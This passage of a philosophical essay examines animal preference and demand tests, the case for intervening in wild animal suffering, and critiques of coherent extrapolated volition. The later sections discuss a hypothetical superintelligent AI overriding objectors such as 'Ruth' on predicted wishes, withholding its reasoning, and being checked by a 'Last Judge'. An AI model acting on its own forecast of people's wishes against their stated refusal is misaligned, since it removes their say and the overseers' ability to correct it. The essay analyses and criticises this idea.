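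In a *preference test* like this one, an animal has two or more options, and the researcher records which it chooses or how long it stays with each. The result ranks the options but doesn't show how much the animal cares which one it gets. A hen may care about floors as little as most people care whether they get grapes or cherries.

*Consumer-demand tests* measure how much the animal cares by making it work for access to something and then raising the price. In one experiment, pigs pressed a plate with their noses to get either food or the company of another pig. As the price rose from 1 press to 30, they pressed more and more for food and got about as much as before. They didn't keep up the same way for company. Economists would say that the pigs' demand for food was less *elastic*, where

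*elasticity = percentage change in the amount obtained ÷ percentage change in price.*

If the effort required for each visit doubles and an animal's visits fall from 20 a day to 18, the elasticity is −0.1. If they fall to 8, it is −0.6, and the animal presumably cares less about what it is visiting than in the first case.

### What mink will push for

Fur farms keep mink in wire cages about 90 cm long and 40 cm wide, with a nest box. Opponents say this frustrates animals that would otherwise patrol a territory, hunt and swim. Defenders answer that farmed mink are healthy and breed well, so they must have adapted to captivity.

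*Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) tested how hard mink would work to reach different resources. The team's manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes eight males and eight females, each living alone in a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six held, respectively, a pool of water 20 cm deep, a raised platform, a second nest made of hay, new objects such as traffic cones, toys such as tennis balls, and a plastic tunnel. The seventh was empty, to show how hard the mink would push just for more space. Each compartment had a one-way door, and the researchers changed the weight on the doors each week, from nothing up to 1.25 kg.

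The mink worked hardest for the pool. It came first on total effort, on the highest price they would pay, on how little their visits fell as the price rose, and on an estimate of how much more they would have paid than they had to. Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, put the average highest price at 2,000 g for the pool, 2,062 g for food and about 1,300 g for the toys or the tunnel. (They describe doors weighing up to 3 kg, so the search for the highest price evidently went beyond the weekly weights in the manuscript.)

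The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, in their urine. It rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment, so the pool clearly mattered to them. Mason and colleagues call the responses to losing food and losing the pool indistinguishable, but 14 animals is a small sample to support that conclusion. The manuscript also reports a test statistic of t = 2.47 for the comparison, which would normally count as a significant difference in a sample of that size, so it may contain a misprint.

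Farmers had bred the mink's ancestors in captivity for more than seventy generations, and the mink themselves had never encountered open water before the experiment. So good health and large litters don't show that a mink has everything it wants, much as the Calcutta widows' lack of complaints didn't show that they were well.

It is harder to tell whether a mink that has never seen a pool misses one. Nielsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which mink paced and chewed their fur more if they had grown up with a bowl of water and then lost it than if they had never had one. Mink may therefore want water partly because they have had it before. Comparisons of mink housed with and without water have also given mixed results. In one, mink with a pool spent 10% of their active time on repetitive, apparently pointless movements, against 29% for mink without one, but other studies found no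 difference.

It also isn't obvious that mink want the water for swimming. Young mink in a large enclosure with a basin spent only about nine minutes a day in the water or at its edge. In another experiment, mink worked as hard for two minutes in a running wheel as for two minutes with water, though free access to one didn't make them work less for the other. Nielsen and colleagues think the water may matter mainly as something to explore. A farmer who wanted to give mink what they want would need to know which explanation is right, and that can't be determined from how heavy a door they will push open.

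### When choices mislead

An animal can't prefer something it hasn't learned about. Hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but a few minutes in the run changed this. Sows used to concrete floors needed several weeks with other floors before their preference for concrete weakened. Researchers can deal with this problem by letting animals try every option before choosing, which is about as close as anyone can come to giving them full information.

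Preferences also change with the animal's situation. Pigs like straw for foraging but hardly care about it while they are at a feeder. They like to lie on it in cool conditions but avoid it in warm ones, and sows want it much more just before giving birth. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, says that most tests assume an animal's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. NC3Rs' *Evaluating enrichment approach 2 preference tests* warns laboratory staff that an animal that picks one of two bad cages may only be choosing the less uncomfortable one.

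What an animal wants can even be a symptom of poor living conditions. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, recalls experiments in which laboratory rats were highly motivated to get opioids. When other researchers housed rats in complex surroundings with company, the rats avoided the drugs. The first rats did want the opioids, but the drugs would have eased the distress of living in their cages. A researcher who looked only at those rats could have wrongly concluded that a good life for a rat includes drugs.

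Animals also choose things that harm them. Fraser and Matthews give the example of trap-nests, which a hen can enter to lay an egg but can't leave until someone lets her out. She may spend hours without food, water or company. Hens keep using these nests, but this doesn't show that they think laying there is worth the confinement, because a hen looking for a nest probably isn't thinking about what happens afterwards. Fish swim away from water containing copper but generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that kill them. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour, but not by its colour.

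A dog that wants chocolate is in much the same position as Fred, who asked for the wrong box. The dog doesn't want to feel sick and doesn't know that chocolate will make it sick. Its owner needs to know only these two things to take the chocolate away, and doesn't have to imagine what a wiser dog would want.

### Would some animals rather not have lived?

Some philosophers want people to intervene on a large scale to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Sebo writes in *Wild animal ethics* that there are quintillions of wild animals, and that the vast majority die within days of birth because many species produce hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves. Others suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predators. If suffering matters regardless of who feels it, nature contains an enormous amount of it that nobody is trying to relieve.

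Kyle Johannsen, quoted in *How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?*, goes further, claiming that at best most animals born in the wild fail to flourish, and at worst most have lives that aren't worth living. Sebo also takes seriously the possibility that some wild animals would be better off not existing. He notes that if wild animals experienced more suffering than enjoyment and nothing could change this, a utilitarian might have to favour paving over much more of nature.

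It is tempting to put this conclusion in terms of preferences, and say that a fish which hatches, starves and dies on its third day would rather not have hatched. But to prefer this, the fish would have to think of its life as a whole and compare it with having no life. There is no reason to think that a newly hatched fish can do either. No experiment could offer it the choice, and its behaviour doesn't help. When it flees from a pike, it shows that it wants to get away from the pike, which isn't a judgement on whether life is worth living. A full-information account would have to give the fish the ability to compare lives, and little of the fish would be left in whoever did the comparing. (Anyone who wanted to include animals in coherent extrapolated volition would face the same difficulty.)

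A supporter of intervention can drop the claim about preferences and say that the fish's life contains more bad than good. That argument is more honest, but it depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose 1,000 fish hatch, 998 die within days, and the two survivors each live a life worth 500 units of welfare. If each early death subtracts 1 unit, the total is 1,000 − 998 = 2, so the brood's lives are barely good overall. If each subtracts 2 units, the total is −996. If the young die before they can feel anything, the total is 1,000.

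*Positive Wild Animal Welfare* argues that writers correcting an idyllic picture of nature have often replaced it with a "hellish" one, exaggerating how much of wild animals' lives is suffering. It questions what they infer from brutal deaths and from how common bad experiences seem to be. The criticism is fair for animals that survive infancy. A hare may spend three years eating, resting and mating before dying horribly in ten minutes, and people are more likely to film the death.

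Observers can also misread effort. According to Franks, decades of research on many species have found that animals often work for food when they could get the same food without working. So someone who counts every hour of foraging as hardship is probably including some of the animal's better hours. This doesn't apply to a starving animal, and it makes little difference to how we should judge the hatchlings' lives. Sebo thinks people can err in both directions. They may underestimate how good nature is for animals by assuming that animals are too much like us, or overestimate it by assuming that they are too different. He expects the answer to vary between species.

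### Self-government and the attentive ranger

Even if wild animals suffer a great deal, people might have reason to leave them alone. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form communities that are competent to run their own lives, and that humans should treat these communities somewhat like sovereign nations. They think humans may still help, for example in a disaster, as long as the community goes on governing itself, but shouldn't permanently manage predation.

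The analogy with human states suits wolves or elephants better than cod, nearly all of which die soon after hatching. Critics such as the philosopher Oscar Horta object that a human state whose citizens nearly all died in infancy would have a poor claim to be left alone. Donaldson and Kymlicka don't treat predation or scarce food as signs that a community has failed, because wild animals have evolved to cope with them. That is true of adults, but not of hatchlings eaten on their first day.

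Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, defends the freedom of individual animals instead. Many animal advocates think liberty is good for an animal only because it lets the animal satisfy its desires. Wilcox's dog, Enzo, likes to eat grass, which sometimes gives him mild indigestion. On this view, Wilcox could stop Enzo without further justification if the pleasure and discomfort were equal, and would have a duty to stop him if the discomfort were slightly greater.

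Wilcox also imagines Florence, a horse on a nature reserve whose ranger plans every minute of her day so well that all her desires are satisfied, but she never chooses anything. He thinks this makes her life worse, just as it would for a man with a severe intellectual disability whose support worker did the same. An animal can't form a life plan, but Wilcox compares it to a builder without an architect, who still determines how a house turns out by laying one brick at a time.

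I'm not sure that Florence's case proves that liberty is good in itself. As Wilcox points out, part of what seems sad about her life is that she never comes to want a swim in *that* lake or the company of *this* horse, and perhaps she would have enjoyed such things. If so, liberty would be good for her because of what it led to. To show that it is good in itself, we would have to imagine a horse without liberty whose life would feel no different if she had it, and I find it harder to feel sorry for her. Demand tests won't settle the matter because, as Franks notes, an animal in such a test is already making choices, so the tests tend to underestimate the value of going from no choice to some.

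Wilcox accepts paternalism when it prevents significant harm. People should let wild animals choose poor nesting sites and less nutritious grazing, but may have a duty to step in if the animals are about to drink from a poisoned pool. This is a sensible rule for animals' choices, but most of the suffering that worries supporters of intervention, such as that of a rabbit with parasites, doesn't come from those choices.

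Delon (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, complains that the case for intervention has largely overlooked agency and freedom. Johannsen, whose book Delon is discussing, does prefer the intervention that infringes liberty less when two would prevent the same amount of harm. Delon worries that this treats liberty mainly as a limit on how people may improve welfare, and gives little thought to agency as part of what makes an animal's life go well.

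The philosopher Eze Paez uses freedom to argue *for* intervention. He holds that an animal's choice is freer when others don't interfere with it, and also when it includes better options. An antelope that must either go thirsty or drink among crocodiles isn't very free, even if no human has ever interfered with her. A second waterhole would give her a better option without taking away the first. This seems right about waterholes, but many interventions would give some animals more options by taking options away from others, such as the crocodiles.

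### Acting without knowing the result

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it, but argue that ecosystems are so complex that nobody has any reason to predict that a large intervention would reduce suffering rather than increase it. They say people need models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and animals' well-being before trying anything like editing the genes of wild species. Sebo gives simpler examples. An animal that someone saves today may die a worse death next month, and contraceptives for carnivores could have effects all the way down the food chain.

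One reply is that animals keep suffering while people wait. Katz (2025) argues in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* that suffering in nature is severe enough to be urgent, and that common arguments for caution therefore fail. But he still favours caution, because an irreversible change could rule out better ways of helping later. He recommends looking for interventions whose risks are small compared with their benefits.

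An example shows why reversibility matters so much. Suppose that an intervention is equally likely to add or remove 100 units of welfare a year for ten years. If nobody can stop it, the expected gain is

*½ × 1,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 0.*

If people can see after one year whether it is working, and stop if it isn't, the expected gain is

*½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = 450.*

So even someone who accepts that the effects are completely unpredictable could have a reason to try something small and reversible. But this works only if people can tell after a year whether the animals are better off, including those they weren't trying to help, and if stopping undoes the damage. A genetic change that has spread through a wild population may fail both conditions.

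### From one cat to a whole population

Someone who holds a struggling cat still for an injection has to believe that the cat would accept a minute of fear to be rid of its pain. She can check much of this. If the cat eats, grooms and plays again after treatment, that is evidence that the illness was stopping it from doing what it wanted. She can also find out which way of holding it is least bad for the cat. Some vets had claimed that immobilising sheep with a pulsed electric current reduced their distress during procedures such as shearing. Fraser and Matthews describe how the researcher Jeffrey Rushen tested this by having sheep walk down a runway to a pen, where he restrained them with or without the current. Over repeated trials, the sheep that received the current became harder to move down the runway. They evidently found restraint worse with the current, though the vets may well have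 meant to be kind.

Vaccinating wild foxes against rabies requires an even more modest claim, that foxes don't want to be ill. If the vaccine is in bait, nobody has to catch them. The effects are harder to predict, since more foxes may survive to compete for the same food. Researchers could vaccinate foxes in some areas and not others, and compare how many animals are thin, injured or diseased over several years. The comparison would have to include the rabbits that foxes eat, as well as the foxes.

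Sterilisation requires a more doubtful claim. A female deer may want to mate and look after a fawn, though she presumably has no view on how many descendants she should have. Someone who sterilises her for her own good has to believe that these wants matter less to her than the food and health she gains by not breeding. Keepers could test part of this by measuring how hard sterilised and unsterilised captive females will work to reach a mate or a nest. They could also compare methods that only prevent conception with methods that remove the urge to mate. The second kind would leave fewer deer frustrated, but partly by changing what they want, as Arneson's pill would have changed him.

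People who propose to reduce an animal population for its members' sake may mean preventing births or killing some of the animals. If they prevent births, they don't override the preferences of the animals they never create, because those animals never exist to have any. Saying that the unborn animals would have preferred not to exist adds nothing to an estimate of how their lives would have gone. If people shoot half a herd of deer so that the rest don't starve, they sacrifice some deer for others, which may be justified but isn't for the sake of the deer they shoot.

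Only someone who kills an animal for its *own* good needs to claim that it is better off dead. A vet can make that claim about a dog with untreatable cancer because she has examined it and found that it has stopped eating, painkillers no longer help, and almost nothing it wants is still possible. She doesn't need to suppose that the dog has a view about death. Making the same claim about a whole population of wild animals would require comparable evidence about each of them, including the ones that are eating, mating and running away.

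## What would coherent extrapolated volition do to people who object?

An official who misjudges what workers want may put some of them into a pension that doesn't suit them. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a single superintelligent AI would act on a judgement about what all of humanity wants, and there might be no way for anyone to leave or complain. Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004 because he thought the programmers of such an AI would have no more right than anyone else to decide the future, and he wanted them to leave that decision to humanity. He also thought that if they wrote down ten moral principles for the AI, they would leave out most of what people care about and get some of the rest wrong.

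Suppose a woman called Ruth wants to grow old and die as her parents did. She has heard the arguments against ageing and still disagrees. Yudkowsky mentions ageing as one of the present world's "background rules" and says he would prefer the opposite, so an AI following CEV might well abolish it. If the AI only offers people a way to stay young, Ruth can decline. But it might instead predict that a wiser Ruth would be glad to live, and keep her alive against her will.

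### The eight clauses

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV has eight clauses. Four of them describe how the AI should change its model of each person:

- *Knew more.* Fred, who asks for the empty box, would ask for the one with the diamond.
- *Thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if she thought for another week.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count it as part of Fred's volition.
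- *Had grown up farther together.* The AI models people talking to and influencing one another over many years, not reaching their conclusions alone in a padded cell.

The other four describe what it should do with the results:

- *Converges rather than diverges.* If the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open.
- *Cohere rather than interfere.* It acts on wishes that support one another, not on those that cancel out.
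- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* It ignores any desire that the person wouldn't want it to take into account.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* It can rewrite the whole procedure, or replace it with something else, if that is what people would want.

Any of the first four could reverse Ruth's wish. If she imagines that an ageless life would mean centuries of frailty, correcting her is like telling Fred where the diamond is. If she wishes she were more adventurous, the AI might consult a more adventurous Ruth, but that changes her character rather than her information. Yudkowsky includes growing up farther together partly to capture the social influences that make people kinder. But a simulated Ruth might give up her wish because everyone around her had stopped ageing and found her odd, and it isn't clear whether that would be moral growth or peer pressure.

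Besides distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person now, Yudkowsky measures spread and muddle. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Ruth's volition would be muddled if she would long to die after two centuries of youth but would beg for more time if she were dying. When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

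### Ten per cent against sixty

Coherence isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but one with invented numbers shows the idea. Multiply each group's size by the strength of its preference and by how clear that preference is, from 0 to 1:

*60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 for the majority,*

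*10 × 4 × 1 = 40 for the minority.*

The minority gets its way. But if the AI wrongly thinks the minority's preference is also half muddled, the score for that preference falls to 20 and the minority loses. Because the AI weighs what these people would want after extrapolation, protesting would help them only as evidence that the AI had misread them.

Yudkowsky also makes it easier for our distant future selves to forbid something than to command it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it would probably justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

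This rule would protect Ruth from having to do things she can't see the point of. But the AI can also override people by forbidding things, such as throwing away a cheesecake. A future self might veto Ruth's death too, because it is irreversible. It's unclear whether the AI would then be forbidding her to die or commanding her to live, and the rule sets a different standard for each. Yudkowsky adds that ruling out a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering people into a narrow range. Preventing Ruth from ever dying would exclude almost every future she has in mind, so it should require a lot of agreement.

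She might not be able to rely on any of this, though. Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had mixed up the *initial dynamic* (the procedure the programmers start the AI with) and a "Nice Place to Live" (arrangements that humanity might later choose). He moved the rules about coherence and influence into the second category, and would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He reasoned that if every change needed a compromise, people could hardly ever remove that requirement or correct the programmers' mistakes. A "sufficiently strong win" might therefore have to be enough to rewrite the procedure completely.

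He treats other reassuring limits the same way, such as the idea that the AI should set a few simple background rules and not manage individual lives. So these protections might be missing when the AI decides what should replace its original procedure, which is its most important decision.

### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky tells human helpers to stop once Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he doesn't apply this to an AI. He imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants the wish because Fred tells the genie to stop arguing and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by granting his wish and shooting him.

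That seems right about the genie, but it only shows that a powerful helper should sometimes refuse a request. If the genie refuses, Fred is no worse off than before he asked. Ruth has only asked the AI to leave her alone. A pharmacist may refuse to sell a customer poison, but this doesn't entitle him to make her take vitamins.

Yudkowsky wanted to restrain human helpers because they extrapolate unreliably and like to interfere. A superintelligent AI could be much better at predicting where a course of reflection would lead. But Ana wanted whichever life she had tried first, so someone also has to choose the course of reflection, and better predictions don't settle that choice. The programmers would make it, at least at first, and they are human too, so Yudkowsky's concern about interference also applies to them. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final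 procedures, each best by its own standard, and doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live.

Even a very accurate AI could often be wrong about the people who object. Suppose it predicts that each of 10,000 people would welcome some change on reflection, and is right about 9,900 of them. Suppose also that the 100 people it misjudged all object now, as do 495 (5%) of the others, who would change their minds on reflection. The AI is then wrong about 100 of the 595 objectors, or 17%, although its overall error rate is only 1%.

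A sensible AI would allow for its own mistakes, but it would need a measure of how often it makes them. Yudkowsky says the programmers shouldn't trust any part of it until they see that it works better than they do. They can check short-distance extrapolations by explaining the answer to people and asking whether those people agree. They can't do this for long-distance extrapolations, which by definition nobody alive would understand. A good record on short-distance extrapolations is some evidence about long-distance ones, but it comes from much easier questions.

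Yudkowsky would also give up the check that friends use. He suggests the AI might say nothing at all to someone who disagrees with it. He thinks arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly, and that an AI that displayed its reasoning would stop people from working out their own philosophies. He doesn't think anyone would have to agree with the AI, since "a CEV has no moral authority". So Ruth could keep her opinion, but she wouldn't learn why the AI had overruled her or be able to point out what it had missed.

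### Regrets that nobody has had yet

Yudkowsky wants the AI to prevent things that would later horrify people. He writes that if they would predictably scream later, "the rules change now". A person's present decision still has some weight, but the predicted regret may outweigh it.

The AI predicts that Ruth would regret dying, and keeps her alive. If the prediction is right, this protects her from a mistake she can't undo. If it's wrong, she may never be able to show that. If she comes to enjoy the extra centuries, that may be because she has lived through them, just as living in the bakery made Ana want to stay there. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem. The AI looks ahead to a future that its own decisions will shape, and he was still trying to stop this from becoming an infinite regress.

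He also expects people to outgrow their need for the AI's judgement. He argues that direct voting is a bad idea because people's decisions don't match their volitions. As people become wiser the two should begin to match, and people could then decide by voting. But this only works if the AI has extrapolated their volitions correctly. If it is wrong about Ruth, she could become as wise as anyone and still vote against what it takes to be her volition, and it would conclude that she wasn't ready. Berlin's ruler reasons the same way when he takes resistance as a sign that his subjects haven't found their real selves.

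### Infants and the majority

Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI should extrapolate everyone separately and give each person what they would want, partly because of what this might do to infants. A six-month-old baby has no plan to become an adult. That idea comes from its genes and its parents. If the AI extrapolated only what is in the baby's mind, it might turn the baby into a very intelligent "super-infant" that never became recognisably human. Yudkowsky thinks this would be following a philosophy "off a cliff", though he allows that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

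Under CEV, other people's volitions would protect the baby. They might define a range of acceptable minds and require anyone outside it to grow into it. This seems a good way to treat infants, since nearly all adults are glad to have grown up. But Yudkowsky raises the same question about people with brain damage and Alzheimer's disease. Margo, who was happy painting the same picture every day, could fall outside the range. So could contented people with intellectual disabilities, if the extrapolated majority kept the prejudice that such lives must be miserable. Extrapolation is supposed to remove such prejudices, but if it failed, these people's own contentment wouldn't be enough to protect them.

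Yudkowsky discusses the risk of a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He accepts this risk mainly because a system that starts out collective can become individual, but not the reverse. If humanity's combined volition wanted everyone to have a private domain that nobody else could touch, the AI could arrange that. If the programmers started with private domains, they would have to decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, and any mistake would be permanent.

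A collective start *could* correct more of the programmers' mistakes, but the argument doesn't show that it would. The majority would have to give up power over the minority voluntarily. Yudkowsky considers that he may belong to the 5% of people whose philosophies would work out to pure libertarianism, and may have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He accepts that outcome as better than being dead.

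An individual start wouldn't necessarily save Ruth either, because the AI would then follow her extrapolated volition instead of everybody's, and if it had misjudged her, it would still keep her alive. A fixed right to refuse, which the AI had to respect whatever it predicted, would help her. When a questioner suggested inalienable rights, Yudkowsky answered that programmers who wrote them in would be taking over the world, and that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that humanity's volition would add a bill of rights itself. A fixed right would protect Ruth even if the AI extrapolated her badly, which is the problem she has more reason to worry about. Yudkowsky worries more that the programmers might choose a right badly and that it would then be hard to remove.

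### A judge with one button

The programmers could check the result before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky suggests they might appoint a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the AI off but not steer it, because steering it would replace humanity's decision with their own. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's 2016 restatement, describes a hypothetical version in which the judge is in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the result to their liking.

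A good future may look terrible to someone from the past, so a judge from the past could veto moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He says even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

If the judge is an ordinary person, her veto doesn't depend on the extrapolation, so it can still work when the extrapolation is wrong. She would presumably notice if the AI were about to kill everyone. She is less likely to notice that it has misjudged Ruth and a few thousand people like her. If she did notice, she could save them only by stopping the whole project, and everyone else would lose whatever cures it would have brought. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV,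 discusses a version in which the judge is also an extrapolated person. He points out that a bad definition of extrapolation could then make the judge ineffective too.

Yudkowsky doesn't want the programmers to keep trying until they like the answer. He would allow them about three attempts.

### What if people want different things?

Critics often ask what happens if extrapolated volitions don't agree. Yudkowsky replies that the AI mustn't force them to. There may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and the project should then fail safely. But he expects a good deal of agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King would both wish everyone well.

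Arbital adds that partial disagreement does little harm. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. If it finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably defined extrapolation in a silly way and should rethink the definition. Arbital warns against redefining it a dozen times, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

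Disagreement protects someone like Ruth, because the AI leaves people alone where their volitions diverge. A greater risk to her is a procedure that finds agreement where there is none. The programmers would be under pressure to build such a procedure, because an AI that found no agreement about anything important would have nothing to do.

Cederborg objects, more fundamentally, that humanity as a whole doesn't want anything until someone chooses a way to combine people's wishes. An individual can complain that a method has misrepresented her, because she already wanted things before anyone extrapolated her, but there is no independent "will of humanity" for a bad method to misrepresent. People also disagree about how to combine their wishes, and different methods give very different results.

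### Bargaining with people who want others to suffer

One method that Arbital discusses borrows a *parliamentary model* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for weighing rival moral theories. Each person has a delegate who negotiates over what the AI will do, and who can use most of their influence on the few issues that person cares about most. A small group of vegans could protect animals this way, because few people would strongly want to hurt animals once a superintelligent AI could provide for everyone.

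In Bostrom's original version, the delegates negotiate knowing that if they don't agree, one of them may become dictator at random. Cederborg pointed out what this does if some people sincerely want others to suffer. Suppose that 99% of people want a pleasant future, worth 1 to each of them, and 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. If the talks fail, a member of the majority can expect

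*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.*

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, which is worth 0. So the majority would rather hand over every resource in the universe than let the talks fail, as long as the 1% agreed not to hurt them. The 1% could demand even more if they wanted to do more harm. If the hell were worth −1,000, the expected value would be 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the majority would accept an outcome much worse than getting nothing.

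A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argued that human preferences have limits, so past a certain point a worse hell isn't much more of a threat. Cederborg answered that the problem arises even without such extremes. If Steve wants everyone else punished but will give this up for a bigger share of the galaxies, he gets more than his neighbours just because he is hateful.

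Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't smart enough to implement CEV. His concession doesn't help future objectors much, because he had thought the flaw protected minorities.

Removing the random dictator creates the opposite problem. If any option that beats every other in a straight vote must win, then a 51% majority that would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer can make them suffer. In ordinary politics the majority probably wouldn't try, because the minority could fight back. Another suggestion is to allow only actions that make nobody worse off. Cederborg says that with billions of people no such action exists, since even doing nothing makes someone worse off.

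### Dave's knuckles

Cederborg thinks these problems have a common cause. An AI that does what a group wants gives each member almost no say over which wishes *about that member* it adopts. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. Dave and the others agree about everything else, have no views about autonomy, and feel equally strongly about the knuckles. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but giving him a real say over wishes about himself would mean leaving him alone, so no AI can do both in every case.

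A defender of CEV could answer that real people have views about autonomy, that most of them would be appalled by rewriting a man's mind to stop a harmless habit, and that extrapolation would presumably make them more tolerant. That is probably true for a habit like cracking knuckles. But Dave is then safe only because other people's extrapolated values happen to favour leaving him alone. If the AI extrapolates those values wrongly, he has no other protection.

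Cederborg suggests a rule that would give him some. The AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if

1. it counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The rule would stop the people who want to punish Steve. It wouldn't stop people who want to override him for his own good, since the first condition lets them in. If Ruth's neighbours want the AI to keep her alive because they care about her, their wish counts, whatever she says. Dropping the first condition would protect Ruth, but then nobody's concern for a baby or an unconscious patient would count unless the AI could work out what they "would approve" of, which means extrapolating them again. (The second condition also doesn't say whether it is the actual Steve or an extrapolated one who has to approve.)

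A commenter on Cederborg's LessWrong post doubts that anyone will build an AI like this, because developers would rather have one that follows their instructions. Cederborg replies that an obedient AI might come first and CEV later. Arbital recommends this order because it considers CEV far too difficult for a first attempt, and it suggests starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

### Who gets a vote

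The programmers also have to decide whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital proposes including every human alive when the AI starts, even young children and uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, but not the dead, other animals or any aliens. Its argument for this is mainly political. Alice can't easily persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, so they may all settle on including everyone. If the extrapolation showed that people would think it fair to include the dead or animals, the AI could add them later.

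A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this choice is obvious. A rich person might want votes weighted by present influence, and a parent of many children might want votes for future generations. If the aim is to avoid conflict, equal votes may fail, because they take influence away from the investors, researchers and officials who could stop the project.

Arbital's own safeguard gives some of these people more power. Suppose that 90% of humanity turned out to be "selfish bastards", who even after reflection would happily let people own artificial minds as slaves. To guard against this, Arbital proposes that the AI should

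1. work out what everyone's combined volition would do,
2. extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and let them accept or reject the result but not edit it,
3. if they reject it, repeat the first step without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power, and
4. shut down if the contributors reject that too.

This could prevent a disaster, but an ordinary objector like Ruth has no veto. Only people who helped to build the AI have one, and their extrapolated selves would be the ones to use it. In the third step, someone could lose part of their vote because of how the AI predicts they would behave with absolute power, which they have never had and may never have wanted. According to Arbital, they couldn't fairly complain, since they would have ignored everyone else in the same way. That is a good answer if the prediction is right,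 but a person the AI had misjudged would lose part of their vote without having done anything.

The modelling might also create beings who could object. Yudkowsky admits that a detailed enough simulation of a person could become a person. He would forbid such simulations, though he worries that this would bias the results. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in warning that an AI might run huge numbers of simulations of human history or natural environments for research, and that the minds inside them could suffer.

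### Asking a squirrel

Moret's main concern is that CEV leaves out every sentient being that isn't human. He compares it with a version that extrapolated only men's volition. The men might care about women's interests after enough thought, but nobody would accept that arrangement if women could be included directly. Animals would depend on humans in the same way, and he thinks they have more to fear, because people have already bred and killed enormous numbers of them for their taste. An AI that neglected them might spread wild animals to other planets, or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. Moret therefore proposes *Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which the AI would extrapolate the volition of all sentient beings, adding new beings as they came into existence.

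Arbital replies that the AI would include animals later if humanity's volition wanted it to. A reply like that wouldn't reassure women in a world where only men had votes, which is a good reason not to rely on human goodwill. Arbital admits that some of its arguments for excluding animals would also justify excluding everyone except the project's contributors. It then relies on the point that animals aren't part of the political process and can't withdraw their support, which explains why people might leave them out but doesn't show that this is fair.

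One difficulty for Moret is that wild animals vastly outnumber humans. Sebo's estimate implies that there are at least a quintillion of them, or more than 100 million for every human. If they all had equal votes with us, Ruth's objection would count for almost nothing, and so would any other person's. One worry raised on Arbital is that extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they ruled over other animals and made them suffer. Moret accepts that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would look like, but argues that harm to people from it is implausible.

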